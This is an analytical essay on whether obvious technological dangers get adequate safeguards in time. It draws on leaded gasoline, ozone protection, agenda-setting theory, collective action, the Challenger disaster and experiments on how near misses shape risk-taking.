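# Do conspicuous technological dangers get adequate safeguards in time?

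## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Societies protect themselves from dangerous technologies with laws, engineering standards, inspections and habits. Many people assume that this works well for obvious, dramatic dangers, because everyone can see them, and badly for subtle ones. Someone who believes this and wants to prevent as much harm as possible should leave the obvious dangers to others and look for the hidden ones.

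Two famous cases fit the claim poorly. The first is leaded gasoline. In October 1924, tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive that stopped engines from knocking, drove workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey violently insane and killed several of them. The top headline in the *New York Times* was "Odd Gas Kills One, Makes Four Insane." Kovarik (1994), in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, counted about 124 articles on the dispute in New York's daily papers between 1924 and 1926. Leaded gasoline still stayed on sale for the rest of the century. According to the UN Environment Programme's press release *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), 117 countries were still using it in 2002. The last filling stations to sell it, in Algeria, stopped in July 2021.

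Governments acted to protect the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light, although nobody can see or feel it thinning. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* notes that before 1974 people had not realized an ozone hole was possible. Governments have since phased out more than 99% of the production and use of the chemicals controlled under the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty. WMO (2026), the World Meteorological Organization's latest ozone bulletin, ranks the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. WMO expects the layer to return to its 1980s levels by the middle of this century.

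Both cases are hard to classify. The refinery deaths were conspicuous, but the slow poisoning of people who breathed exhaust was much less so, although a Yale professor warned of it within days. Ozone loss is invisible, but it became conspicuous once newspapers printed maps of the hole. The same danger can become more or less obvious over time, and it can be obvious to factory workers but obscure to everyone else. So it is a bad idea to sort dangers into "obvious" and "subtle" before looking at what happened in each case.

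### Two propositions

The assumption packs two statements together:

1. If a danger is conspicuous, adequate safeguards against it arrive in time.
2. If a danger is inconspicuous, they do not.

Under the first statement, attention is sufficient for protection, and under the second it is necessary. Either can be true without the other. In a very competent society, only the first would hold, because engineers would fix the hidden faults too. In an incompetent one, only the second would hold, because nothing would be done without attention and often not much would be done with it. Leaded gasoline is evidence against only the first statement, and ozone, at least in the years before the maps, is evidence against only the second.

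Let *p* be the share of conspicuous dangers that get adequate safeguards in time, and *q* the same share for inconspicuous ones. The full assumption is that *p* is close to 1 and *q* is close to 0. A much weaker version is that *p* is larger than *q*. If *p* were 30% and *q* were 5%, conspicuous dangers would be six times as likely to get adequate safeguards in time, but 70% of them still would not. Evidence that attention helps is therefore not evidence that conspicuous dangers need no further effort.

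The second proposition is harder to test because any list of dangers will be incomplete. It will omit dangers that nobody has noticed, which makes *q* look higher than it is, and hidden faults that engineers fixed without telling anyone, which makes *q* look lower. There is no obvious way to tell which omission has the larger effect.

### Terms

A danger has high *salience* when it holds the attention of the public and of those who could act on it. At a primary school on a fast road, traffic is a salient danger because parents watch cars brake hard at the gate every morning and the head teacher hears about it every week. The school may also have old lead water pipes, which could be doing the children more harm but which hardly anyone thinks about. Salience is different from size, and one can even fall as the other rises. *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (Arithmetic of Compassion, 2019)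 describes what the psychologist Paul Slovic calls psychic numbing, in which people's concern shrinks as the potential catastrophe grows.

A *safeguard* is a rule, design change, institution or practice that lowers the chance or size of a harm. On the school road, it might be a speed limit, a speed hump or a crossing guard. A safeguard is *adequate* if it brings the expected harm down to a stated standard in practice, so a 20 mph sign that drivers ignore is not adequate. Somebody has to state the standard first, and it has to be specific enough to check, such as "no car passes the gate above 20 mph" rather than "a safer road".

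*In time* means before most of the avoidable harm has happened. A stricter definition would be before the first disaster. A council that builds a speed hump after one child breaks a leg is too late by the stricter definition, though it has probably still acted in time by the looser one.

*Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, looked for specific efforts against severe and complex problems that began decades ahead, without wider scientific concern, experience of similar problems or feedback on whether the effort was working. It covered 20 historical leads and found no clear example, though six seemed worth investigating further. This is weak evidence, because each case got only about half an hour, and the criteria are much stricter than acting before the first disaster. The more useful finding is that even people who seemed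 to be preparing without feedback usually had something to learn from, such as earlier hurricanes before Katrina or, for the Swiss planning their mountain defences, other countries' wars.

### Where salience comes from

A danger can become salient because people can imagine a catastrophe, and nuclear war is the standard example. This can happen before any harm has occurred, which makes it useful for acting "in time" in the strict sense, but people can also fear the wrong thing. By the 1980s many Americans feared an epidemic of cancer from trace chemicals and radiation, and Mazur (1996) argued that growing scientific knowledge could not by itself explain the fear.

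Accidents, by contrast, are easy to report because they have a date, a place and often a visible cause. But by the time one happens, the strict deadline for safeguards has passed. An accident also draws attention to whatever has just gone wrong, which in 1924 was the work inside the refinery rather than the exhaust on the street.

Identifiable victims are a separate source of conspicuousness, although accidents often produce them. A near miss is an accident with no victims. One named child with lead poisoning can hold attention more than a small rise in the average lead level of a million children. Arithmetic of Compassion adds that numbing is worst where people have little connection to those at risk, and future generations are the extreme case.

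Finally, a measurement or a picture can make a danger salient when the senses can't. The ozone "hole" is the area where ozone falls below 220 Dobson units, a measure of how much ozone lies overhead (Kovac 2026, *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*). Mapping that threshold turns a table of readings into a coloured patch over the South Pole. But this requires somebody to be taking the readings. The scientists who discovered the Antarctic loss were doing curiosity-driven research for another purpose, and the European Environment Agency calls the discovery "essentially serendipitous", so it gives little assurance that the next invisible problem will be noticed.

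### The optimistic view

Scott Adams, the *Dilbert* cartoonist who died in January 2026, proposed "Adams' Law of Slow-Moving Disasters". One version, from a phone interview for *Review of Scott Adams' "How to Fail at Almost Everything and Still Win Big"*, a book review on the forum LessWrong, is that "any disaster we see coming with plenty of advance notice gets fixed." On this view, people find a way out if they have enough time. His blog gave as examples that farmers grew enough food to avoid the famine Malthus predicted, the nuclear war he feared as a child never came, drillers kept finding oil, and the American debt did not wreck the economy. Adams also applied the law to the Singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence, which he thought was very probable and expected to turn out all right.

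LessWrong readers criticized the examples. One pointed out that the American deficit had shrunk but the debt had kept growing. Readers also objected that Malthus had only forecast what would happen if population grew without limit, and that the Cold War ended because the Soviet Union collapsed, to general surprise and after several close calls, not because people foresaw a disaster and found a way to avoid it. The most damaging objection was that it is unclear how many of these disasters were ever really coming, since a law about averted disasters needs cases in which a disaster would otherwise have happened.

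The word "fixed" is also unclear. In the comments on the book review, one reader listed tobacco, overfishing and the African slave trade as disasters that nobody fixed in time. Another asked what "in time" could mean for any of them, and argued that the United States had done a good job on smoking in a few decades because people knew the risks and the death toll was falling. A third replied that worldwide deaths from smoking were still rising some six decades after scientists had established the danger, and that a problem is not fixed if it is getting worse. The second and third readers were mostly arguing about different populations and deadlines. Any judgment that a safeguard was adequate and in time has to specify a population and a deadline.

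Others conclude that slowness makes a danger less likely to be addressed. A report by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, holds that slow threats seldom move people to act even when they get attention, because human brains did not evolve to respond to large, gradual dangers. Adams's law accounts for the extra time that slowness gives people to act, but not for their weaker motivation to start.

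Stefan Schubert, a more careful optimist, argued in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) that people who forecast disasters underestimate how hard others will work to prevent them, as if everyone else were sleepwalking. He saw two causes. Extending a trend is easier than reasoning about how people will react to it, and forecasters don't clearly separate predictions (what they would bet on) from warnings (what will happen unless someone acts). Ozone shows the difference. In Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery* (2025), Laura Revell of the University of Canterbury says that emissions at the rates of the 1970s and early 1980s would have destroyed almost the entire layer by the mid-21st century. This was an excellent warning, but it would have been wrong as a prediction because emissions fell.

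Schubert added that a warning of the form "if nobody does anything, there will be a disaster" is easy to dismiss, because everyone knows that some action will follow. An unconditional prediction of disaster has more effect, but if it prompts enough people to act, it turns out false.

His claim is about the error in people's forecasts, and so it is compatible with a great deal of failure. If observers expect society to fail against 80 dangers in every 100 and it fails against 50, the observers have sleepwalk bias, and half the dangers still go unhandled. Schubert was clear about this. He offered the bias as one consideration that stronger ones might outweigh, and he warned that optimistic predictions can defeat themselves as well. He also listed conditions that make real sleepwalking more likely:

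- The catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react.
- It is uncertain, or the people who matter can't easily observe it. His examples were the financial crisis and possibly artificial general intelligence.
- People can observe it, but it is not salient enough, especially to voters, to beat more immediate concerns (climate change).
- Conflict gets in the way, as before the First World War, or each party waits for others to bear the cost.
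- The problem is technically harder than it first looked.

The last two conditions allow even a fully conspicuous danger to go unhandled, so Schubert's view, though optimistic, is weaker than the first proposition. Writers on AI risk have since linked to his post when arguing about whether society will fix AI's problems by default.

### What a fair test would need

One reader replied to Schubert that the way to find out was to gather a representative sample of predictions and warnings and check how they turned out. Nobody in the discussion had such a sample. The reader could think of disasters that people had averted and others, such as climate change, that had happened despite warnings, so trading examples would not settle the question.

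This was a good reply, though a partial sample did exist. Syracuse professor Allan Mazur had re-examined public controversies over technology collected by an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless. The grant abstract on Grantome describes a pool of more than 40 case studies, and Mazur's 2004 book used 31, dating from 1948 to 1971. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book in Resources, reports that 18 warnings proved valid and 13 did not. The amount of news coverage had no relation to whether a warning was true. This result is useful on salience, but it doesn't answer the reader's challenge, because Mazur asked whether the warnings were right and not whether anyone acted on the right ones in time. Lawless had also picked public controversies, so every danger in the set was conspicuous and the set contains no evidence about the second proposition.

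Other collections are larger or more detailed but less representative. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) acknowledges that most of the cases in its two volumes are "false negatives", hazards that nobody acted to prevent despite early warnings. In the first volume, the gap between warning and effective action was often decades and sometimes more than a century, as one would expect from a set made up mostly of failures.

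In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation and accepted only four as false alarms: the 1976 American swine flu campaign, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn blight. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and in another third the science was unsettled. To count as a false alarm, a case had to have led regulators to act, and later evidence had to show with high confidence that the suspected risk was absent. This strict standard partly explains why they found so few false alarms and Mazur found so many. They conclude that false positives are rare compared with false negatives, but their cases can't support that comparison because neither set was a representative sample. Critics of regulation supplied much of the list of alleged false positives, and the agency's editors chose the false negatives.

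Without a proper sample, the next best thing is to ask the same questions of every case, whatever its outcome. The agency did a version of this in its first volume, asking each author for the first credible scientific warning, the main actions or inactions that followed, the costs and benefits, and the lessons. Testing the two propositions requires a slightly different record, with six entries. The right-hand column shows the entries for the imaginary school road.

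| Entry | What it records | The school road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First credible warning | When someone with evidence first described the danger | 2010: a teacher logs car speeds and writes to the council |
| Wide attention | When the public and those who could act took notice | 2014: a car hits a child |
| First binding safeguard | The first measure with legal or physical force | 2015: a 20 mph limit, which drivers ignore |
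| Date it became adequate | When harm fell to the stated standard in practice | 2018: speed humps |
| Harm in the meantime | The damage between the warning and adequacy | Three injured children |
| Whether it lasted | Whether the protection held | 2023: a road crew removes the humps and speeds climb again |

The *warning-to-safeguard lag* is the number of years between the first credible warning and the first binding safeguard that worked. Here it is eight years, from 2010 to 2018. Measuring from the accident to the speed limit would give only one year and make the council seem fairly quick.

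The first entry is the easiest to get wrong. The European Environment Agency's 2001 volume *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first reports of radiation injuries to 1896, the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898 and the one about CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, to 1974, though it grants that people may have missed earlier clues. With hindsight, it is easy to pick the earliest person who turned out to be right and forget the others who sounded just as sure and were wrong. Officials who act on a false alarm waste money and, as Mazur points out, lose credibility that they need for the next risk. A warning should therefore count as credible only if people at the time had some means of telling it from a false one. In Mazur's cases, warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution proved true more often than those from government agents or advocacy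 groups, so the source of a warning is a rough guide. True warnings can also come from outside such institutions, as when Rachel Carson, writing as a journalist and a citizen, warned in *Silent Spring* of the damage from DDT.

The harm done before safeguards arrive can usually be estimated only as a range. The agency found costs and benefits the hardest of its four questions, and its editors saw no credible way to reduce them to one figure. The cost of prevention tends to be immediate and to fall on someone who can say how much it is, while the cost of doing nothing is spread over many people and many years.

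Wide attention has its own row because the agency's four questions don't cover it, and the two propositions can't be tested without it. Attention can't have produced a safeguard that came before it, and where the safeguard came decades after the attention, being conspicuous was not enough.

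## How attention could lead to safeguards, and where it can fail

As leaded gasoline shows, a danger can make headlines long before protection arrives. To see what goes wrong in between, it helps to split the route into five steps:

1. People notice the danger and establish its cause.
2. Enough people demand action.
3. A workable safeguard exists.
4. Those in charge adopt it, over whatever opposition there is.
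5. Someone enforces it and keeps it up.

The order can vary, since engineers may have a fix ready before anyone wants one. Some safeguards also skip a step. A mechanic who finds a cracked weld can repair it without a public outcry, and most hidden faults that get fixed are probably fixed this way. But all five steps are usually needed when a danger calls for a new law or would cost somebody a lot of money to remove.

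The numbers in this example are made up. Each entry is the chance that a danger gets through a step, given that it got through the earlier ones. Multiplying the five entries gives the chance that it gets through every step.

| Step | Starting point | Notice is certain | Attention also helps steps 2 to 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Notice and cause | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Demand | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
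| 3. Workable safeguard | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 4. Adoption | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 5. Enforcement and upkeep | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All five | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.55 |

With the starting values, each step is at least 70% likely to succeed, yet the danger still goes unhandled nearly three times in four. If people were certain to notice the danger, the chance of handling it would rise by only three percentage points, because they were already likely to notice. If a hidden danger had a 10% chance of being noticed and the same odds at later steps, its chance of being handled would be about 3%, and certain notice would multiply that by ten.

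So the dispute about conspicuous dangers is over how far attention improves the later steps. Even with the large improvement in the last column, 45 dangers in 100 still go unhandled. For the overall chance of handling a danger to reach 90%, the five steps would need to average about a 98% chance of success each.

The steps also share causes. An industry that funds research casting doubt on step 1 may lobby against step 4 and then press for fewer inspectors at step 5, so in practice it is hard to raise one number without changing the others.

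### Noticing the danger and its cause

A danger can come to light through a rising statistic or complaints about an existing programme. John Kingdon, a political scientist whose 1984 book still shapes the study of how issues reach governments, thought such evidence often needs the help of a crisis or disaster, which he called a focusing event, to get attention. His definition was loose, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes how Thomas Birkland tightened it. Birkland's event is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of possible future harm. The harm falls on a definable place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time. This timing matters because it gives officials and companies no head start in deciding what everyone else will hear.

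Birkland called these *potential* focusing events, because nobody can tell beforehand which disasters will change the agenda, and many never do. DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19 fit the definition of a focusing event poorly, because it wasn't sudden, experts had expected something like it, and it wasn't confined to one place. It still had a profound effect on what Congress discussed and what the *New York Times* covered.

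Finding the cause is often harder than noticing the harm. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, reports Birkland's view that an event's effect depends on how clear its causes and harms are, whether the public already cared about the subject, and whether organised groups are ready to use it. Suddenness can make the cause harder to establish. An event that looks unforeseeable tends to have more influence, but DeLeo and colleagues point out that it also lets the people responsible blame chance. If everyone agrees that a crash was bad luck, the process can stop at the first step even though the whole country is watching.

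### Turning worry into demand

People tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how this habit can spread a belief through a society. On the imaginary school road, one parent sees a car brake hard and posts about it. A second parent, who has never paid attention to the traffic, takes the post as evidence and repeats it. A third has doubts but signs the petition anyway, so as not to look careless about children. Kuran and Sunstein would say the second parent is part of an informational cascade and the third is part of a reputational one. Together these make an availability cascade, in which every new voice makes the danger easier to recall and therefore more believable. Kuran and Sunstein call people who start such cascades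 on purpose availability entrepreneurs.

This is the best reason to expect attention to help at step 2. Kuran and Sunstein agree that such campaigns can alert people to problems neglected for years. But false or exaggerated fears can spread through the same process. Their examples of costly errors include the scare over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, and they propose shielding civil servants from public pressure. That would slow the response to real dangers as well as false ones. Still, Mazur found that news coverage was no guide to whether a warning was true, which suggests that they were right to distrust public pressure.

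Public demand for safeguards can also focus on one part of a danger and miss the rest. Signé describes a 2024 study by Schiff of social media and Congress, which found that public attention to AI led policymakers' attention only when people were discussing its economic side. Public discussion of AI ethics had no such effect, although policymakers were increasingly discussing ethics themselves.

And demand wears off. Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, set out an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

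1. Experts or interest groups worry about a bad situation that the public ignores.
2. The public discovers it with alarm, and with great confidence that someone can solve it quickly.
3. People gradually realise what a solution would cost, including what they themselves would have to give up.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, bored or uncomfortable, and a newer issue takes over.
5. The problem lingers with little attention and occasional revivals.

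Downs thought that conditions were usually far worse before the public took an interest than when it did. If he was right, public attention often comes after much of the harm has been done, and then doesn't last long.

### Having something to adopt

There may be no time to invent a safeguard after a danger attracts attention. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) lays out Kingdon's account of this, now known as the multiple streams framework. The framework describes three streams that run mostly independently: problems competing for attention, solutions that specialists are working on, and politics, including elections and the public mood. Major change happens when all three come together during a brief "window of opportunity", such as the one after the Chernobyl reactor disaster, but most windows close before anyone uses them.

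The streams move at different speeds. Attention can jump to a new problem overnight, while a solution may need years of discussion among researchers, officials and interest groups. It has to look technically feasible and affordable, fit the specialists' values, and have some chance of being accepted by the public and elected politicians. So the people who succeed tend to have a proposal ready and wait for a suitable problem. If a council builds speed humps on the school road the month after an accident, its engineer probably drew them up three years earlier.

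Cairney and Zahariadis add that policymakers may give a problem sustained attention only when they know that a solution exists. The attention would then be partly a result of the available solution. A study that found more safeguards where there was more attention would therefore overstate the effect of attention, because problems that are easy to fix would attract more of it.

The framework also has a weakness as a theory, because after any successful reform an analyst can say that the streams had met. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who are sympathetic to the framework, acknowledge the criticism that many studies using it fail to define and measure its main concepts consistently. The framework works better as a list of things that may be missing than as a way to predict which dangers get safeguards.

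New technologies pose a further difficulty at this step, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. A planned road, for example, can be moved by redrawing a line on a map, but nobody finds out how fast people drive on it until it is built and moving it would mean knocking down houses. Attention doesn't help at the early stage, because people can't usefully attend to effects that haven't appeared. Collingridge advised choosing technologies that remain easy to correct, but someone has to make that choice before there is anything to be alarmed about.

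### Getting it past the opposition

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why a small group can beat a large one even when the large one has more at stake. Suppose a rule would save ten million people $5 a year each and cost ten companies $3 million a year each. The public would gain $50 million and the companies would lose $30 million, so the rule is worth having. But no sensible person spends a weekend lobbying for $5, especially as they will get the $5 anyway if others do the work. Each company has a $3 million reason to hire a lobbyist. (These numbers are made up too.)

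Public attention can offset companies' political advantage for a while. A politician who would quietly do them a favour may not want to do it in front of cameras. During a scare, millions of people may also act on a shared interest for a few weeks, which Olson argued they normally won't do. DeLeo and colleagues credit the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill with breaking a long deadlock in Congress over the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

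The opposition can also be broader than a handful of companies. Downs thought the problems most likely to go through his cycle were those in which a minority suffers from arrangements that benefit "a majority or a powerful minority". He gave the example of American car owners, who benefited from a ban on spending fuel taxes on public transport while the urban poor went without decent buses. More attention doesn't obviously help in a case like that, because the majority may just learn what they stand to lose.

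Attention can also mobilize both sides of a dispute. DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings in the United States take up much of the political agenda but don't often change policy, because when a subject is bitterly contested, each side fills the debate with its own version of the problem. Some reformers deliberately avoid publicity. Signé describes research on advocates who put a proposal forward in small pieces, so that decision-makers commit to each piece before they can see the full change. If that approach works, publicity could make step 4 harder.

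An issue can therefore get on the agenda without producing a rule. Signé cites a refinement of Kingdon's model that has two windows. In the first, a problem is matched with a proposed solution, and in the second, politicians decide on it. A party with a veto can stop the proposal at the second window however well it did at the first. In a later revision of that model, the first window produces only a "policy commitment", such as a minister's promise of action on the day of a disaster.

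### Keeping it working

By the time a rule needs enforcing, the public is often losing interest or has already moved on, the fourth and fifth stages of Downs's cycle. The regulated industry still cares, because it pays the costs every year. Downs was fairly optimistic, arguing that agencies founded during the burst of interest almost always survive it. He cited the Office of Economic Opportunity, created for the War on Poverty, but Congress replaced it in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981. Some of its programmes, such as Head Start, survived.

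Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested the idea on a larger scale in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*. They coded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and sorted them by policy area. Almost every area had at least one clear peak decade, and the peak came during or just after the period of greatest public concern. Activity then fell, but not to its earlier level. In areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, it was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

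These data support Downs's claim that an issue never quite goes back to where it started. They are weaker evidence about protection, because they count abolishing or reorganising an agency as activity but don't count twenty years of excellent inspections by an agency that stays unchanged. DeLeo and colleagues add that a new law after a disaster isn't evidence that anyone has learned from it, since many such laws just give existing programmes more money, with no assessment of whether those programmes work.

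The made-up example kept step 5, the chance that a safeguard lasts, at 0.8 in every column. If safeguards adopted in a panic are more likely to decay afterward, and their chance of lasting is, say, 0.5, the 0.55 in the last column drops to 0.34. Most of the gain from attention in the middle steps would then be lost.

### The deadline

Getting through all five steps is enough only if it happens soon enough. Counting from the moment the danger arises, the condition is:

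time to notice + time to decide + time to build < time to harm

"Build" includes everything needed to make the safeguard work, such as training inspectors or replacing equipment. "Harm" means most of the avoidable harm or, under the stricter definition of "in time", the first disaster.

Attention shortens the first two terms. A frightened legislature can pass a bill in a week after ignoring it for ten years. Attention has much less effect on the third term, because concrete takes about as long to set, and factories about as long to build, however worried people are.

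Safeguards against a fast-moving danger can come too late even when everyone is alarmed. If an outbreak starts with 100 cases and doubles every three days, there will be about 100,000 cases after 30 days. A protective equipment factory that takes 60 days to build would open too late, even if people noticed the outbreak on the first day and decided to build the factory that afternoon. Only an existing factory or a stockpile would help, and someone has to pay for it before the outbreak, when hardly anyone is worried.

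Attention can also come too late when a danger is irreversible, because the harm can become unavoidable long before anyone sees it. Suppose a chemical takes 20 years to seep from the soil into the drinking water. When the first people fall ill, the alarm may be immediate and a ban may follow within a month, but another 20 years' worth of the chemical is already seeping towards the water. People can fix a weak safeguard after it fails only if the harm is reversible, so the first safeguard against an irreversible danger has to be good enough.

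Collingridge's dilemma makes the condition harder to meet. The longer people take to notice a danger, the more has come to depend on the technology, and the longer the safeguard takes to build.

### Catastrophes with no precedent

Much of the attention that leads to safeguards depends on experience, such as focusing events, easily recalled examples and accumulated failures. Some of the largest dangers provide no such experience. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the legal scholar Wiener (2016) uses the title phrase for the mishandling of rare catastrophic risks, which people neglect because they have no past cases to remember. He contrasts this with the familiar tragedy of the commons, in which people deplete a shared resource because each gains by taking more. Societies can learn from experience to prevent that depletion, as when fishermen agree on quotas after several bad years.

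The public tends to worry more than experts about familiar, vivid risks, but Wiener finds that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophic ones. He also argues that the strongest reason to act early is the inability to learn from experience, not the uncertainty people usually cite. A society can manage a small hazard by trial and error even when it is very unsure about it, but not a hazard where the first error could be the last. He doesn't think this justifies acting on every frightening story, and he warns that badly chosen precautions can create catastrophic risks of their own.

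If Wiener is right, the neglect starts at step 2, with dangers that experts have already noticed. But people can fear things that have never happened. Kingdon wrote that a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience can focus attention, and Birkland's definition covers events that only suggest future harm. The scares over minor risks that Kuran and Sunstein describe show that people can demand regulation after little damage. Governments have sometimes acted without an accident. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, they agreed not to put nuclear weapons into orbit, although no orbiting nuclear weapon had ever harmed anyone.

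So a lack of experience doesn't make neglect inevitable. But the treaty was an unusually easy case at step 4, because no country had to dismantle orbital bombs already in service. Imagining dangers can also lead people to focus on the wrong one. Near misses might be a better substitute for experience than imagination, because they actually happen and nobody has to die. That depends on whether people who escape a disaster take it as a warning or as evidence that they are safe.

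## Experiments on near misses and on avoiding shared disasters

### Normalization of deviance

The best-known account of people treating near misses as evidence of safety is about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in a booster rocket, past the rubber O-rings meant to seal it. The design allowed for no damage to the rings, but engineers had known since the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, that hot gas could damage them.

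In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how engineers responded to damaged rings in the space shuttle's booster joints. After studying the damage, they concluded that the joint still had enough safety margin and recorded the risk as acceptable. They then judged later damage against what they had already accepted, and the 24 flights before the disaster returned safely. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*, a phrase that writers have since applied to many other organisations, including AI companies. On the eve of the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in the cold, and their managers overruled them. Vaughan found that the managers had mostly followed the safety rules, contrary to the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken them to keep to a schedule.

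One disaster can't show how strong this tendency is, because nobody investigates all the accepted anomalies that turned out to be harmless. To measure its strength, researchers need to give similar people the same decision with and without a near miss.

### Escaping by luck

*How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports experiments on near misses, which Dillon, Tinsley and Peter Madsen later described in the *Harvard Business Review*. In one, business students, NASA staff and contractors rated a fictional manager who had skipped safety checks on an unmanned spacecraft. Some read that the mission went smoothly, some that a design flaw would have ruined it if the sun had not happened to be in the right place, and some that the flaw destroyed it. Those who read about the lucky escape rated the manager about as highly as those who read about the smooth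 mission.

In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley had participants drive a simulated Mars rover. All of them learned that a severe sandstorm was 95% likely and that such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels, so driving on meant about a 38% chance of losing the rover. One group also read that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Three-quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

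Some of this boldness could be reasonable. If a driver thinks the true chance of damage is equally likely to be 40% or 10%, three safe crossings should lower her overall estimate from 25% to about 17%. Dillon and Tinsley responded by separating the risk people calculate from the risk they feel. On their account, people count a near miss as a success and feel safer, regardless of the statistics. It's hard to tell from the rover result alone how much of the gap comes from feeling and how much from sensible updating.

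*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people's response to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. The experiments used hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People made riskier choices when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, which researchers call a *resilient* near miss. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened, a *vulnerable* near miss, encouraged precautions. For example, if a car skids to a halt at a school crossing, a parent may conclude that the brakes work. If she also learns that a child had stepped off the kerb a second earlier, she is more likely to ask for a speed hump.

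Expertise doesn't seem to remove the effect. According to Newswise, the same three researchers found it in both professional risk experts and the general public in their 2011 hurricane and flood studies. In a later hurricane experiment, reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), people who read about a harmless near miss took fewer precautions than people who read about a damaging one or none. Reading about the harmless one made participants more optimistic in general but didn't change their willingness to take risks. People also differ in how they tend to interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 respondents, that measures this tendency. Their scores predicted their responses to a new disaster scenario.

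These participants read about a near miss. In *The day after the disaster*, Liang, Rakow and colleagues (2022) examined what people did after experiencing one in a computer game. They pooled seven experiments with 841 students, who chose a house in one of three villages in each of 400 rounds. One village was safe. The other two paid more in a normal round but suffered disasters, which cost the player many points if they hit the chosen house. The screen always showed the exact risks.

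Players became slightly more cautious when a disaster hit their neighbours but spared their own house. The share who moved house rose by 8 percentage points in one risky village and 14 in the other, an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. A direct hit raised the share by 45 and 53 points. Disasters in another village had no detectable effect. This fits the vulnerable reading of near misses, since players could see the wrecked houses around their own, whereas a nuclear false alarm leaves no visible damage.

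Evidence from real hurricanes is thinner. de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, surveyed 871 Florida residents as Dorian approached in 2019, and 255 of them again several months after it missed. Average worry about flooding fell from 2.6 to 2.4, and the other measures of perceived flood risk did not change significantly. Worry would probably have fallen anyway once the storm was gone, so this is only weak support for the near-miss effect.

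The most useful evidence on organisations comes from airlines. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, analysed US carriers from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other companies' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without clear signs of serious danger. This matches the laboratory pattern, even though airlines have safety departments and a great deal of money at stake. However, the finding is a correlation, and the industry is unusually safety-conscious. It also means that companies can learn from a near miss instead of a disaster only if somebody makes the danger plain.

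### Dread and rare disasters

Slovic also studied why some hazards alarm people more than others. *Perception of Risk* (1987) summarises surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards on many characteristics. The ratings varied mainly along two dimensions. *Dread risk* combines lack of control, potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. *Unknown risk* is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood by science. Nuclear reactor accidents scored high on both dimensions, while microwave ovens scored high only on unknown risk.

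The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted it regulated. The unknown dimension was less closely related to the demand for regulation. If that holds generally, a new, invisible and slow danger will not create much demand for safeguards unless it also looks catastrophic. But the surveys measured what people wanted (step 2), not what governments did.

Liking a technology can also make it seem safer. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* reports two successful replications of an earlier experiment on this effect. People told that a technology was more beneficial judged it less risky, and people told that it was riskier judged it less beneficial. A useful product may therefore get less scrutiny than an equally dangerous useless one.

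The village game could test for dread in players' behaviour because its two risky villages were equally dangerous for any one house. In one, a disaster struck in about 1 round in 10 and hit 9% of the houses, while in the other it struck in 1 round in 100 and hit 90%. Players tolerated the risk more easily when disasters were frequent and small. The first time a disaster hit their own house, 28% of players left that village, compared with 52% in the village with rare, widespread disasters.

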